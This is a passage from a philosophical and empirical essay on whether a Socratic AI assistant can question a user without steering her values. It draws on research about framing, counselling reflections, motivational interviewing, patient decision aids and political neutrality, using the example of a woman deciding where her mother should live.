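*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) points out that the order of facts within a single case might also matter. An assistant that sums up Ruth's position has to mention either the falls or her mother's wishes first.

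The participants were all judging imaginary people. Ruth's opinion of her mother is probably steadier than anyone's opinion of a man on a bridge, at least on the points she has already thought about.

### What a question takes for granted

An assistant that takes no side can still steer through the assumptions in its questions. Suppose Ruth is considering where her mother should live. If the assistant asks, "How will you feel when she falls again?", it assumes that her mother will fall. If it asks, "When did you realise she couldn't cope?", it assumes that she can't. Ruth can object, but she then has to stop answering and argue with the question. The broadest assumptions are the hardest to notice. For example, "Would she be better off in the home or the flat?" leaves out sheltered housing, a live-in carer and her brother's spare room.

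Even wording that assumes nothing false can make a large difference. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked their participants to imagine a disease that will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving no one. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. The study also used a similar pair of scenarios about a nuclear accident. In whichever scenario they saw first, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording was "saved" and 79% when it was "die". Among non-philosophers, the figures were 43% and 83%.

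The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that these choices may be reasonable, because people could read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts know the numbers are meant to be exact, so if Mandel were right, the effect should have been smaller for them, and it wasn't. The wording also influenced people's choices less in the second scenario they saw, which is hard to explain if they were just reading the numbers differently.

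An assistant that checks facts for its user, as Lara and Deckers want, will constantly face this choice. If one in five residents of a care home falls each year, four in five don't. Both statements are accurate, but Ruth would probably find the second more comforting.

### Follow-up questions and summaries

An interview can begin fairly and become one-sided through its follow-up questions. Suppose Ruth says that her mother wants to stay but isn't safe. If the assistant asks how she can be sure of the first claim, it should ask the same about the second. Otherwise, her mother's wishes will start to look like the doubtful part of the story.

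Teng and colleagues' instructions show how a chatbot can steer without taking a side. It is sensible to ask about a manager's motives, and also to ask who else lost out on the promotion. The chatbot steered by asking mostly one of these sorts of question. A model that did the same by accident, because of habits it had picked up in training, would look no different to the user.

Rules that a developer adds for good reasons can also make follow-ups uneven. Reflecti-Mate tends to drop thoughts that produce short answers, which avoids nagging, but people may give short answers about whatever hurts most. If Ruth answered a question about her promise with "I don't know", the program might move on to the heating.

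An assistant's view can also enter the conversation through its summaries. Ruth says that she can't bear the phone ringing at night. An assistant could sum this up as "You're worried about your mother's safety at night" or as "You need some relief." Ruth might accept either, since there's some truth in both, but the first leads to questions about alarms and night staff, and the second to questions about her brother or a week's holiday.

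People seem to take up an assistant's language. Rahman and colleagues compared each participant's advice with messages from that person's own chat and from someone else's chat with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the person's own chat, by about 5 to 7 percentage points, and was closer to it in meaning. The longest run of shared words was usually only one or two, so participants weren't copying. People who took up more of a model's language didn't shift their values more, so this doesn't explain the move towards personal focus. But an assistant's wording can still end up in what people write as their own opinion.

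### When to stop

Whoever decides when a conversation ends also influences the view a person leaves with. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) tracked people's positions turn by turn as they discussed an issue with a language model. People were most likely to change their position, or how strongly they held it, early in the conversation. From about the 21st turn, their views mostly stayed the same, and some who had wavered returned to their original view. They may have thought the matter through by then, or they may just have been tired. An assistant that stops after five questions will end many conversations while the person's view is still changing.

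A rule about when to stop can steer people even if every question is fair. Suppose each of Ruth's answers is equally likely to move her one step towards the flat or one step towards the care home. The assistant asks up to five questions, but stops as soon as she is one step closer to the flat than when she began. In 11 conversations out of 16, she will finish one step closer to the flat. In the other five, she will finish closer to the home, by an average of 2.2 steps, so the average movement over all the conversations is zero. A researcher who looked only at that average would conclude that the assistant had no effect.

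Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, but a developer might easily tell an assistant to finish once the user has reached an insight. A change of mind looks much more like an insight than "I still think she should move" does. Ruth's conversation ended when she said that the trouble might be the phone ringing at night, which seemed a good place to stop. If the assistant had then asked who would hear her mother fall, Ruth might have gone back to favoring the care home.

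## Have human questioners managed not to steer?

Teachers, counsellors and doctors were trying to question people without directing them long before there was software for it. Most seem to have steered people somewhat, often without noticing. Designers of Socratic assistants can still learn from them, because some studied transcripts of counselling sessions and used the results to decide what a neutral questioner should do.

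### Values clarification in schools

In *Values and Teaching* (1966), the American educators Louis Raths, Merrill Harmin and Sidney Simon argued that teachers should stop telling pupils what to value and ask them questions instead. They cared more about how a child arrived at an idea than about what the idea was. On their account, something counts as a child's value only if it meets seven criteria. She must have chosen it freely, from alternatives, and after thinking about the consequences of each. She must prize it and be willing to affirm it publicly. She must also act on it, and do so repeatedly.

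In a well-known exercise from a 1972 handbook by Simon and two colleagues, pupils list twenty things they love to do. They put a dollar sign beside anything that costs more than three dollars, an A beside things they do alone and a P beside things they do with people. They also mark whatever wouldn't have been on the list five years earlier. The teacher asks what they notice but doesn't comment on whether the activities are worthwhile.

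Critics said that this taught relativism, the view that no moral opinion is better than any other. The website Christ in the Classroom objects on religious grounds that pupils had no absolute standards and decided by what felt right. A sample dialogue in the 1966 book gives the critics some support. A pupil asks whether the class can decide for themselves whether to be honest in tests, and the teacher says no, they can decide what to value, but the teacher will insist on honest tests. A twelve-year-old could easily mistake a teacher's silence about her own view for a claim that all views are equally good.

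The criteria also aren't neutral. A child who keeps her parents' religion without ever considering another fails the second one, so the method favours values people choose over values they inherit. Ruth probably learned to keep promises in much the same way.

The charge of relativism and the complaint that there was too little research were both still unsettled a decade later, when Taffee surveyed nine experts, including Raths and Harmin, in *Values Clarification Ten Years Later*. Alan Lockwood's 1978 review found no convincing evidence that the lessons improved pupils' self-esteem or adjustment, and criticised the design of many of the studies. ASCD's *In Search of Effective Character Education* reports that the studies in James Leming's 1980s reviews consistently found no significant change in outcomes such as pupils' thinking about values, self-concept, dogmatism and attitudes to school.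 If the lessons had so little effect, they probably didn't turn many children into relativists.

A few studies did report changes. Dixon compared eight low-scoring pupils who did exercises based on the 1966 book with eight who had cookery lessons. The first group improved significantly more on every item of one scale and on 46 of the 64 items of another, which is remarkably uniform for sixteen children. In Taiwan, 顏 and 翁 gave ten lessons to 102 fifth-graders and found that their moral judgements and conduct improved compared with 105 pupils who had no extra lessons. Both studies treated change in a particular direction as success. Raths and his colleagues had done the same. They were neutral about which values a child ended up with, but not about the child's behaviour, since they promised that the method would make children less apathetic.

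### What Carl Rogers did when he said "uh huh"

The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed non-directive counselling in the 1940s. The counsellor gives no advice and mostly reflects, repeating or rephrasing part of what the client has said. In *Client centered therapy*, Rogers (1986) says most schools, businesses and families assume that people can't choose suitable goals for themselves and need guiding towards them. He contrasts this assumption with his own trust in people.

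Reflection can still be selective, because a counsellor can't repeat everything. In 1966 the psychologist Charles Truax tested whether Rogers did this. Clinical psychologists rated excerpts from one long, successful course of therapy for how empathic, warm and directive Rogers was, and for nine kinds of client behaviour. His responses varied with five of the nine. For example, he responded more favourably when the client showed insight or spoke in a style like his own. Four of those five behaviours increased over the course of the therapy, while three of the other four didn't change.

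Truax studied only one therapist and one client. Seven of the nine results fitted his theory, but if each had an even chance of fitting, seven or more would fit about 9% of the time. The influence could also have run the other way, with Rogers warming to a client who was getting better. In *Equipoise and Equanimity in Motivational Interviewing*, Miller (2012) says Rogers denied responding selectively, but thinks a counsellor could easily do so without being aware of it.

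Bozarth (2026) cites an earlier study, by William Snyder in 1945, which found that non-directive therapists were consistently non-directive. Both findings can be true, because a therapist who never gives advice may still sound more interested in some remarks than in others. (Bozarth also notes that Rogers and his colleagues were the first to study recordings of therapy, so Rogers had helped to make this sort of check possible.)

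Center for Studies of the Person's *The Psychotherapy of Carl Rogers* counts 93 times that Rogers said "uh huh" or something similar in one 45-minute interview, or about once every 29 seconds. It interprets these as pauses for understanding, not as agreement. But *The Therapist as Conditioned Stimulus* recounts that experimenters in the 1950s and 1960s used much the same sound to influence what people talked about. Whether Rogers steered the conversation therefore depends on when he made the sound, regardless of what he meant by it.

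An experiment can separate the counsellor's influence from the client's progress. King (1968), in *Verbal Conditioning and Transfer Effects in an Interview Setting*, randomly assigned 75 students to five groups of 15. Four groups had three 20-minute interviews about college life, and the fifth had none. In the first interview, the interviewer only encouraged students to go on when they fell silent. In the second and third, he reflected the positive remarks students made about themselves in one group, the negative remarks in another, both in a third and neither in the fourth.

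| What the interviewer reflected | Positive remarks, first and third interview | Negative remarks, first and third interview |
|---|---|---|
| Positive remarks | 2.5 → **5.7** | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Negative remarks | 2.9 → 3.8 | 1.9 → **5.1** |
| Both | 2.7 → **4.7** | 1.9 → **3.9** |
| Neither | 2.7 → 2.7 | 2.4 → 1.9 |

When the interviewer reflected only negative remarks, the positive share of what students said about themselves fell from an average of 60% per student to 43%. When he reflected both positive and negative remarks, students made more of each, and the average positive share hardly changed (59% to 55%). So a questioner who reflects both kinds can get someone to say more with little effect on the balance between them.

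King also gave the students questionnaires before and after, and the selective reflections had no detectable effect on how they rated themselves socially or as students. With 15 people per group, he could have missed a modest effect, but his results are a reason not to assume that people who change what they say during a conversation have also changed what they think.

### Steering on purpose

Talk seems to matter more when someone is undecided about a real choice. William Miller began developing motivational interviewing in the 1980s, largely for people with drinking and drug problems, and later worked on it with Stephen Rollnick. The counsellor listens much as Rogers did, but wants the client to change. When the client gives reasons for changing (which Miller and Rollnick call change talk), the counsellor reflects them back and asks for more. When the client defends the way things are (sustain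 talk), the counsellor acknowledges it politely but doesn't pursue it.

Suppose Ruth says, "She isn't safe there, but I promised her." A counsellor who wanted her to choose the care home could reply, "You're frightened that she'll fall", and then ask what else frightens her. Ruth would give one argument of her own after another for the care home. According to Miller, people tend to move towards a position they have argued for, as long as the matter is important to them and they don't feel pushed. Miller and Rollnick, in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, deny that the method is a way of tricking people into doing what you want. Ruth might still want to know about it beforehand.

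A randomised trial in New Zealand by Sellman and colleagues (2001) compared motivational interviewing with non-directive counselling for people dependent on alcohol. The main difference was whether the counsellor tried to draw out change talk. Six months later, the people who had received motivational interviewing had lower rates of heavy drinking. Those who had received non-directive counselling did no better than people who had only the usual treatment, which is weak evidence that non-directive counselling did not steer them.

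### How a counsellor can stay neutral

Miller thinks counsellors should decide consciously whether to steer. He would stay out of a client's decision about having children, but would try to get a man to stop injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine. For cases in between, he likes a test suggested by his colleague Terri Moyers. The counsellor imagines a waitress who is on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay the counsellor's salary, and asks whether she would be happy for the counsellor to have no opinion about the client's choice.

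Center for Care Innovations' *Glossary of MI Terms* defines equipoise as consciously avoiding guiding a client towards one choice and exploring the options equally. Miller recommends doing this with a decisional balance, in which the client goes through the advantages and disadvantages of each option. The counsellor gives both sides equal attention in what she asks about, asks the client to expand on, affirms, reflects and summarises. Miller and Rollnick provisionally concluded that this isn't motivational interviewing, because it doesn't aim for change. It does rely on what they had learned about steering, since a counsellor has reason to balance her reflections only if she knows they influence people.

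The procedure does seem to reduce steering. In a trial with 509 heavy-drinking students, Carey and colleagues (2006) found that motivational interviewing reduced drinking, but had no detectable effect when they added a decisional balance. They suspected that the exercise had reminded students what they liked about drinking. In another study, LaBrie and colleagues (2006) found that student drinkers drank less after going through both sides with an interviewer, but the interviewer had then asked them to expand only on their main reasons for drinking less.

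Even a fully balanced exercise can affect people differently. In four experiments, Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) asked people to consider the good and bad consequences of pursuing a personal goal. Those who hadn't yet decided to pursue it became less committed, while those who had became more committed, apparently because they were defending their decision. The exercise might put Ruth off the care home if she were still wondering about it, but make her surer if she had already made up her mind.

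A counsellor also has no obvious way to tell whether she has stayed neutral. In *Comments on "MI in Equipoise"*, Miller raises this problem and argues that the client's failure to reach a decision can't be the test, because the client came for help in reaching one.

### Patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website for someone whose best medical choice depends partly on what she cares about. It describes the options and how likely the benefits and harms are. Many aids also include a values clarification exercise, which shares little with the school lessons except the name. For example, a woman deciding whether to have a knee operation might rate how much she minds pain, time off work and the risk of infection. Some programs then calculate which option fits her ratings best.

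Decision aids have much better evidence behind them than the other practices. Stacey and colleagues' 2024 Cochrane review covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Twenty-one of the trials measured whether people made an informed choice that matched their values, and people who used an aid were 75% more likely to do so than people who had usual care. Across the review, people who used an aid also knew more about their options, but there was no clear difference in how much people regretted their decisions.

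Aids can also change what people choose. In the 2017 edition of the review, about 14% fewer people chose major elective surgery after using one, although this result was only borderline significant. Men who used one were also less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer. As with Ruth and the pendant alarms, this isn't a fault if people chose differently because they knew more.

Those results combine the effects of the facts and the exercises. Witteman and colleagues (2021) looked at the exercises specifically and found that they reduced the share of choices that conflicted with people's values by about four percentage points. Exercises that calculated how well each option fitted a person's ratings did best. This is slightly awkward for supporters of the Socratic assistant, because those exercises resemble the early advisers that Lara and Deckers criticised for leaving the user too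 little to do.

A better match also has two possible explanations. The patient may have changed her choice to fit her values, or she may have adjusted her ratings to fit the choice she was already leaning towards. A researcher who measures values only once, around the time of the decision, can't tell which happened.

### A Socratic dialogue at a bank

The German philosopher Leonard Nelson turned Socratic questioning into a method for groups in the 1920s. His pupil Gustav Heckmann later set out rules for the facilitator. The first is to keep her own opinion on the subject to herself. *The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe, 2025) describes a modern version at a Dutch bank. An outside facilitator spent two and a half hours with seven employees who worked on software for detecting fraud and terrorist financing. Their question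 was "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?"

Each participant offered a personal experience that raised the question, and the group voted for one to examine. A legal specialist had once taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had given money to an Islamic foundation. The specialist thought she sounded harmless, but had to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and then transfer her call. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

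The others first questioned the specialist about what had happened. Some were eager to argue, and began questions with "Don't you think that…?" The facilitator cut these short or had people rephrase them. Then everyone said what they would have felt, thought and done in the specialist's place. One data scientist would have supported the procedure and not felt so bad about it. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to protect the customer from it. The group didn't have to agree, and its conclusions included both "A human mistake is more acceptable than a mistake made by a machine" and "Machines can assess more consistently and objectively than humans." It finally settled on a duty to protect human dignity as the central issue.

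The facilitator may have been scrupulously fair, but the group spent most of the session on a case in which the system was wrong and an innocent woman suffered for it. If the group had voted for a case in which the software caught someone a sympathetic employee would have let through, it might have discussed public safety instead. Nobody had to intend this, since stories in which something went wrong are usually more interesting and a group that votes will tend to pick them.

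Wilders and colleagues argue that the dialogue helped participants develop practical wisdom and the courage to speak up. The evidence is thin because they had no comparison group and didn't follow up on what participants did afterwards. They identified these virtues later, from a note-taker's minutes. Wilders also discloses having belonged to a Socratic dialogue group as a hobby.

### What software can copy

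Some of this would be easy to put in a prompt. An assistant could ask for a real experience before discussing principles, reflect something from each side when a person is torn, and check its own questions for a hidden "Don't you think". A developer could search thousands of conversations for the kind of pattern Truax looked for in one.

The decision about when to be neutral is harder to copy. A counsellor makes it for one client at a time and can change her mind. If Ruth mentioned that her brother had been emptying their mother's bank account, most counsellors would stop giving equal attention to both sides. A developer has to anticipate such cases for users she doesn't know.

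It's also unclear how much it matters that the listener is a person. In King's experiment, students who had been interviewed were less anxious afterwards than those who hadn't, whichever remarks the interviewer reflected. King suspected that this came from the personal contact. If so, a chatbot might do less good. It might also steer people less, if reflections influence them partly by seeming to show another person's approval. But Rahman and colleagues found shifts after ten minutes with a chatbot, which is a reason to doubt this.

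The group dialogue would lose the most. A program can provide disagreement, since CONSIDER can supply an opponent, but the bank's employees were disagreeing with colleagues, some of whom worked on the system they were criticising. Wilders et al. suggest leaving senior managers out of early sessions so that people will speak freely. People don't need that precaution to speak freely to a chatbot, so talking to one gives them little practice in saying what they think at work.

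## Is a neutral questioner possible in principle?

A questioner can have a neutral aim and can come close to equal treatment. It can't guarantee a neutral effect, and for some decisions it isn't even clear what a neutral effect would be. The argument against neutrality has three premises:

1. An interview is finite, so someone has to select the questions.
2. The selection can affect where a person ends up.
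3. No rule for selecting questions is free of values.

The conclusion is that no questioner has a neutral effect. Lang relies on the third premise when he asks what would govern a Socratic assistant's questions if it really were open to all values.

### Testing the premises

If an assistant has ten good questions for Ruth and time for five, it can choose and order them in 30,240 ways. Unlimited time wouldn't remove the need to choose. An assistant that asked all ten would still have to pick one of more than 3.6 million orders, and Ruth's answers would keep suggesting new questions.

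The choice of questions can clearly affect people's answers, since even professional philosophers judged the same act differently depending on which case they saw first. But someone who has thought about a question for years may give the same answer whatever the assistant asks, and effects in opposite directions may cancel out across many users.

To refute the third premise, someone would have to find a selection rule that involves no judgement about what matters. An assistant could pick questions at random, but only from a list that somebody wrote. If the list has six questions about falls and two about loneliness, Ruth will mostly hear about falls. The assistant could let her choose the subject, but she would probably choose whatever already worries her and never reach what she has overlooked. It could ask whatever would reveal most about her, but then someone has to decide which facts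 about her are worth knowing.

The procedural values that Lara allows, such as respect for evidence, are still values, and they often don't settle which question to ask. Suppose Ruth overestimates both how safe the care home is and how quickly a neighbour would answer a pendant alarm. Both are factual mistakes, and respect for evidence gives no reason to correct one before the other. Lara also imagines SocrAI learning that following a user's vague idea to the end works better than pointing out the vagueness. He sees no danger in this, because the goal is only better reasoning. But the assistant would still be choosing which of Ruth's vague ideas to follow.

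So the third premise looks right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it, because a rule can reflect its author's values and still have a neutral effect. If a developer who prized family loyalty wrote questions too weak to change anyone's mind, their effect would be neutral. The premise does imply that no questioner can be sure of having a neutral effect on everyone.

It would also be hard to tell whether a questioner had succeeded in being neutral. Patten defines neutral effect relative to "an appropriate baseline", and Ruth has several possible baselines. She might have decided alone, or after talking to her brother, or after reading the care home's brochure. The same conversation could count as a strong push relative to one of these baselines and no push relative to another.

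Whether an assistant's effect is neutral also depends on which effect is measured. Patten adapts a distinction from the philosopher Joseph Raz between how many people hold a view of the good life and how easily they can live by it. An assistant might not change how many people choose the flat, but might help those who do to plan for the nights, while those who choose the care home end up no better prepared. Its effect would then be neutral on the first measure but not on the second.

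### Are a neutral aim and equal treatment enough?

Political philosophers have had a similar argument about the state. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in a reference book on Rawls edited by Jon Mandle and David Reidy, explains how Rawls tried to justify principles of justice without assuming any particular view of the good life. He imagined people choosing these principles from behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their own view of the good life. To give them a basis for choosing, he assumed that everyone has an interest in developing a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a view of the good life. They would therefore choose equal basic liberties, which people need to develop both abilities. Rawls denied that his assumption about people's interests relied on the truth of any complete moral or religious doctrine.

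According to Patten, Thomas Nagel objected that the set-up presupposed an individualistic outlook, in which the best anyone can wish for is to follow their own path without interference. Much the same objection applies to Lara's assistant, which has no official view about care homes but assumes that people have an interest in reasoning well and deciding for themselves.

Raz was more sceptical still, and titled one section of *The morality of freedom* "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), he also argued that neutrality could be harmful, because valuable ways of life need political support and some cherished parts of a culture might not survive without it.

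Patten replies to objections like Nagel's that the reason for being neutral doesn't have to be neutral itself. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway because it wants to remain friends with Sweden. That isn't a neutral reason, but the United States is still neutral in the dispute. Similarly, a developer might make an assistant neutral about care homes because she believes people should run their own lives. This much weakens the third premise, because values in the selection rule don't make the assistant less neutral between Ruth's options unless they favour one of them.

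Patten describes three ways a state can treat different ways of life equally, and an assistant could adapt all three. First, the state can stay out of the matter and apply the same general rules to everybody. An assistant does something similar by asking "What makes you think that?" about every position. Second, the state can provide services that nearly everyone needs, such as a fire brigade. An assistant can likewise check facts and clear up ambiguous words. Third, the state can support each way of life separately, as when a council builds a skateboard park for some residents and a swimming pool for others. An assistant taking this approach would ask both who would hear Ruth's mother fall in the flat and how she would cope with losing her home.

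The last method is the most useful to Ruth because it gives her something specific to think about on each side. It also requires the most judgement, since someone has to decide that the two questions are comparable. General questions don't require that judgement, but they suit people who can easily put their reasons into words.

Patten's main reason for state neutrality is fairness, which doesn't carry over to the assistant. If a town spends tax money on an expensive lacrosse facility and provides nothing comparable for other interests, residents who don't care about lacrosse have to pay for other people's hobby. Nobody forces Ruth to pay for the assistant's opinions, and she can stop using it.

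A better reason for neutrality in Ruth's case is that she asked for help examining her own values. If the assistant argues for the care home instead, it is doing something she didn't ask for, even if the argument is good. Patten thinks the state's reason to be neutral is strong but can be outweighed, and the same seems true here. If Ruth mentioned that her mother had stopped taking her insulin, the assistant shouldn't look for a balancing question about the advantages of staying in the flat.

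A neutral aim and equal treatment are enough to make an assistant fair, but a developer still can't justifiably promise that it won't influence anyone. Lang points out that an adviser with no influence would be useless. He thinks the choice is between influence that leaves people's own judgement intact and influence that doesn't.

### Do the standards favour some ways of life?

Suppose Ruth's friend Miriam, an observant Jew, faces the same decision about her father. She tells the assistant that she will do whatever her rabbi advises, and it replies, "But what do *you* think?" The assistant would ask anyone that, but the question implies that Miriam hasn't finished thinking, and she may believe that asking her rabbi is the sensible way to finish.

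The objection is that an assistant's procedural standards already favour people who work things out for themselves over people who live by authority, tradition or faith. This objection is stronger for some standards than others. Consistency is rarely a problem, since scholars in many religious traditions have spent centuries reconciling one text with another. Respect for evidence is a problem mainly when an assistant demands evidence for something the believer did not mean as a factual claim.

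The main obstacle to neutrality is that the questioner favours independent judgement. By Lara's standard of autonomy, Miriam's obedience might not count as self-government until she had examined it. The values clarification lessons in American schools also favoured independent judgement.

The best reply is to adopt a less demanding idea of self-government. Patten bases neutrality on an interest in "self-determination", meaning the ability to pursue the view of the good life one holds, whether or not one chose it independently. In this sense Miriam runs her own life when she follows her rabbi, and the assistant should treat her deference as one of her commitments. It could help her act on it well by asking whether the rabbi knows that her father's mind is clear, or whether she expects a binding ruling or only advice. If she wanted to question the deference itself, she could say so.

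Patten does not extend the state's duty of neutrality to outlooks that would deny other people their self-determination, because someone who demands respect for his own choices can't consistently ask for help in overriding everybody else's. If Miriam's brother said that their father's wishes don't count because sons make the decisions, an assistant could challenge that without being unfair. The duty still covers outlooks in which people choose obedience for themselves.

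Rawls (2005) says in *Political Liberalism* that religions based on the authority of a church and a sacred text aren't themselves liberal but, fundamentalism aside, can support a constitutional democracy. A believer might likewise find an assistant's questions useful for one decision without agreeing that every belief must be tested this way.

How hard the assistant should press Miriam depends partly on what it means to respect her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two answers. Raz emphasises that people can revise their views in response to argument, so giving someone reasons to think again can be a way of respecting them. Martha Nussbaum replies that some doctrines are so much a part of people's search for meaning that a government that denigrates them treats their followers as less worthy. The question "Do you have any reason for that besides what you were taught?" comes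 close to denigrating a doctrine, although questioning and denigrating aren't the same.

The reply makes the standards fairer to Miriam without making them neutral. Even an assistant that questions her gently is asking her to give reasons for something she may always have done without any, and people sometimes rate a value differently after analysing their reasons for it. No assistant that examines a way of life can be neutral about whether to examine it. Its developer can at least tell people beforehand what sort of help it offers, and some may reasonably decline it.

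### When different orders lead to different views

People who object that a questioner is biased usually assume that better questioning would have led the person to an undistorted view. There may be no such view if reflection is path-dependent, meaning that its result depends on the order in which the person considers things, even if she eventually considers them all.

Ruth can't accept all three of these claims:

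- A capable adult may run risks with her own life.
- Her mother, who wants to stay in the flat, is a capable adult.
- Her mother must move.

Suppose she becomes attached to the first two claims she considers and gives up the third. The three claims can be considered in six orders, and each comes last in two of them.

| Claim Ruth considers last | What she concludes instead | Where her mother lives |
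|---|---|---|
| Capable adults may run their own risks | A family may sometimes overrule a capable adult | Care home |
| Her mother is a capable adult | Her mother can't judge this risk properly | Care home |
| Her mother must move | Her mother may decide for herself | Flat |

All three results are consistent, and Ruth has considered the same claims each time. If she doesn't want to reopen the matter, each result is also stable. In the formal model of reflective equilibrium, one starting point can also lead to different results when the program breaks ties at random.

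Real people can go back and reconsider, so different orders of questions may still lead them to the same conclusion. This probably happens when a view depends on a factual mistake, because the person can discover the mistake whatever order the questions come in. It's much less clear that it happens when someone has to weigh a promise against a risk.

On one view, the undistorted result is whatever Ruth would value if she knew every relevant fact and could reflect for as long as she liked. Some philosophers go further and hold that the values of such an idealised self determine what a person ought to value. But with full information, Ruth would know how often residents fall and still not know how much a promise counts against a broken hip. She would also have to take in the information in some order, and that order could affect what she ends up valuing.

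Someone would also have to specify what ideal reflection involves, such as whether Ruth should be calm or deeply moved, and whether she should think alone or argue with other people. If her present preferences decide this, they may conflict with each other or be mistaken. If her idealised self's preferences decide it, the account is circular, because a process that brainwashed her could also leave her convinced that it was the ideal way to think. Lang notices a similar circle in his own design. If users could revise the method by which their adviser decides whether to accept revisions, an adviser that approved such a change would be giving up the method it had used to approve it.

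Still, if nearly every reasonable order of reflection would lead Ruth to reject tricking her mother into the home, a conversation that leaves her in favour of the trick has gone wrong. The idea of an undistorted result makes sense for conclusions like this one, which nearly all reasonable orders of reflection reach. Where different orders lead to different conclusions, a researcher can still compare people who used the assistant with people who didn't. But the second group isn't undistorted either, because their views may depend on chance events, such as which relative phoned first.

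Some choices may have no right answer. Lang draws on the philosopher Chang's idea of hard choices, in which neither option is better and the person has to make one worth choosing by committing to it. If the choice between the home and the flat is like this, the assistant can't lead Ruth away from the correct answer, but it could still make a choice that should have been hers.

### Steering, learning and endorsement

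Ruth can learn something from a question that also steers her. For example, a question about falls might lead her to find out about pendant alarms, and what she learns might move her towards the flat. So the useful question is whether she now has a reason she can assess for herself.

Landes and colleagues offer a way to tell whether someone has learned a thing on authority or seen it for herself. Finding out that the authority was unreliable gives her grounds to doubt it only in the first case. In their example, Rahij has a running joke of telling his colleague Sonja, a biologist, that she has messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she realises that she did make a mistake. She learned something true even though he knew nothing about the mistake and wasn't being serious.

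Suppose Ruth discovered that a company selling pendant alarms had built her assistant. She could still check that an alarm would bring a neighbour within ten minutes, so she would keep that reason for changing her mind. But if she had changed her mind only because the assistant kept sounding doubtful about the care home, she would have no such reason to check.

The test has a weakness, because people can see something for themselves and still get a one-sided view. Landes and colleagues mention an investor who hands a business partner an incriminating balance sheet with a knowing look. The partner can read the figures without trusting the investor, but may never learn there was a second balance sheet. A person's change of mind should therefore also hold up after they hear what the questioner left out.

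Many people would add that Ruth herself should have the final say. Reflective endorsement means that a person still accepts a changed view after learning how the change came about and having time to reconsider. The criterion is attractive because nobody else has to know what she ought to think. It can also expose some bad changes, such as those that depended on secrecy or a passing mood.

It works less well when the questioning has changed the standards a person uses to judge the change. Suppose that over a month an assistant asks Ruth 60 questions, 45 about independence and 15 about what families owe each other. She comes to care much more about independence than about family loyalty. The developer shows her these figures and gives her two weeks to think. She says she's glad it happened: "I was managing Mum because I couldn't stand worrying about her."

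Suppose the numbers had been the other way round. Ruth comes to care more about family loyalty, sees the figures, takes her fortnight and is equally glad. "I was calling it her freedom because the visits wore me out," she says. Both versions of Ruth meet the criterion, because each judges her old view by values she acquired from the questions and finds it inadequate. So her endorsement can't show that the questioning was fair, or that one set of values is more truly hers than the other. Lang similarly warns that if a user accepts a belief about herself from an adviser, it may become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

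Asking Ruth beforehand doesn't fully solve the problem. She could agree in advance to a kind of questioning, and it would be wrong to use a kind she had refused. But she can't approve the resulting values before she understands them. Lang cites the philosopher Agnes Callard, who describes people trying to acquire a value, such as a love of music, before they can fully grasp their reasons for wanting it. If a change counted only when the earlier self had approved it, most of what people learn about music, or about being a parent, wouldn't count.

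Lara's account of autonomy also suggests checking that a change fits into the person's life story without a sudden break. This check is reasonable for drugs and brain stimulation, but it's a poor defence against the influence of questions, because sixty small nudges over a month would fit into Ruth's life story much more smoothly than one sudden insight.

Asking people whether they endorse a change is therefore a better way to rule it out than to approve it. If Ruth learns how the assistant questioned her and rejects the change, that is strong evidence that something went wrong, but her acceptance would be much weaker evidence that nothing did. Her acceptance would mean more if she still held the same view after a second month with the proportions reversed, though the first month would already have changed the person answering.

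## What if a value is not open to trade?

Ruth asked for help with her thinking, so the assistant has her permission to question what she says. Its questions may eventually reach a protected value, such as the promise she wouldn't break for £10,000 from her brother. Asking her how much money would be enough would probably offend her, and there may be no such amount. The assistant can still usefully ask what the promise requires of her, and what she would do if keeping it put her mother's life at risk.

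### Anger at people who do the sums

Fiske and Tetlock observe in *Taboo Trade-offs* that people are morally offended when asked what their children, friendships or loyalty to their country are worth in money. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied this reaction in experiments in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*. They call a trade-off taboo if it sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, such as money, and tragic if it sets two sacred values against each other.

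In the first experiment, students from campus political groups judged routine purchases, such as paying a cleaner, and taboo ones, such as buying votes, body parts or the right to adopt an orphan. Outrage averaged 4.48 for the taboo purchases and 2.68 for the routine ones, on an index that combined anger, harsh judgements and a wish to avoid anyone who approved. Libertarians showed little outrage at either kind, so what counts as taboo depends partly on the political group people belong to.

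In the second experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who runs a hospital. In the taboo version, he can spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny or on equipment and salaries. In the tragic version, two boys need the only available liver. Robert decides either quickly and easily or after long and difficult thought.

| Robert's choice | Outrage after a quick, easy decision | Outrage after a long, difficult decision |
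|---|---|---|
| Taboo: he saves Johnny | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Taboo: he funds the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Tragic: he saves either boy | 4.37 | 3.18 |

Even when Robert saved Johnny, people were angrier if he had needed to think about it. When he had to choose between the two boys, they were less angry if he had taken his time. The experiment varied time and difficulty together, so people may have been reacting to how hard he found the choice rather than how long he took. Either way, this is a problem for a Socratic assistant, which is meant to make people think for longer. If Ruth spent an evening working out what her promise was worth in pounds, she might think less of herself even if she then kept it.

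People also seemed to want to make amends, which Tetlock and colleagues call moral cleansing. Participants who read the taboo version were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read the tragic one (4.88 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale). The researchers accept that these participants may have felt tainted by the story, or that it may just have reminded them that hospitals are short of livers and money.

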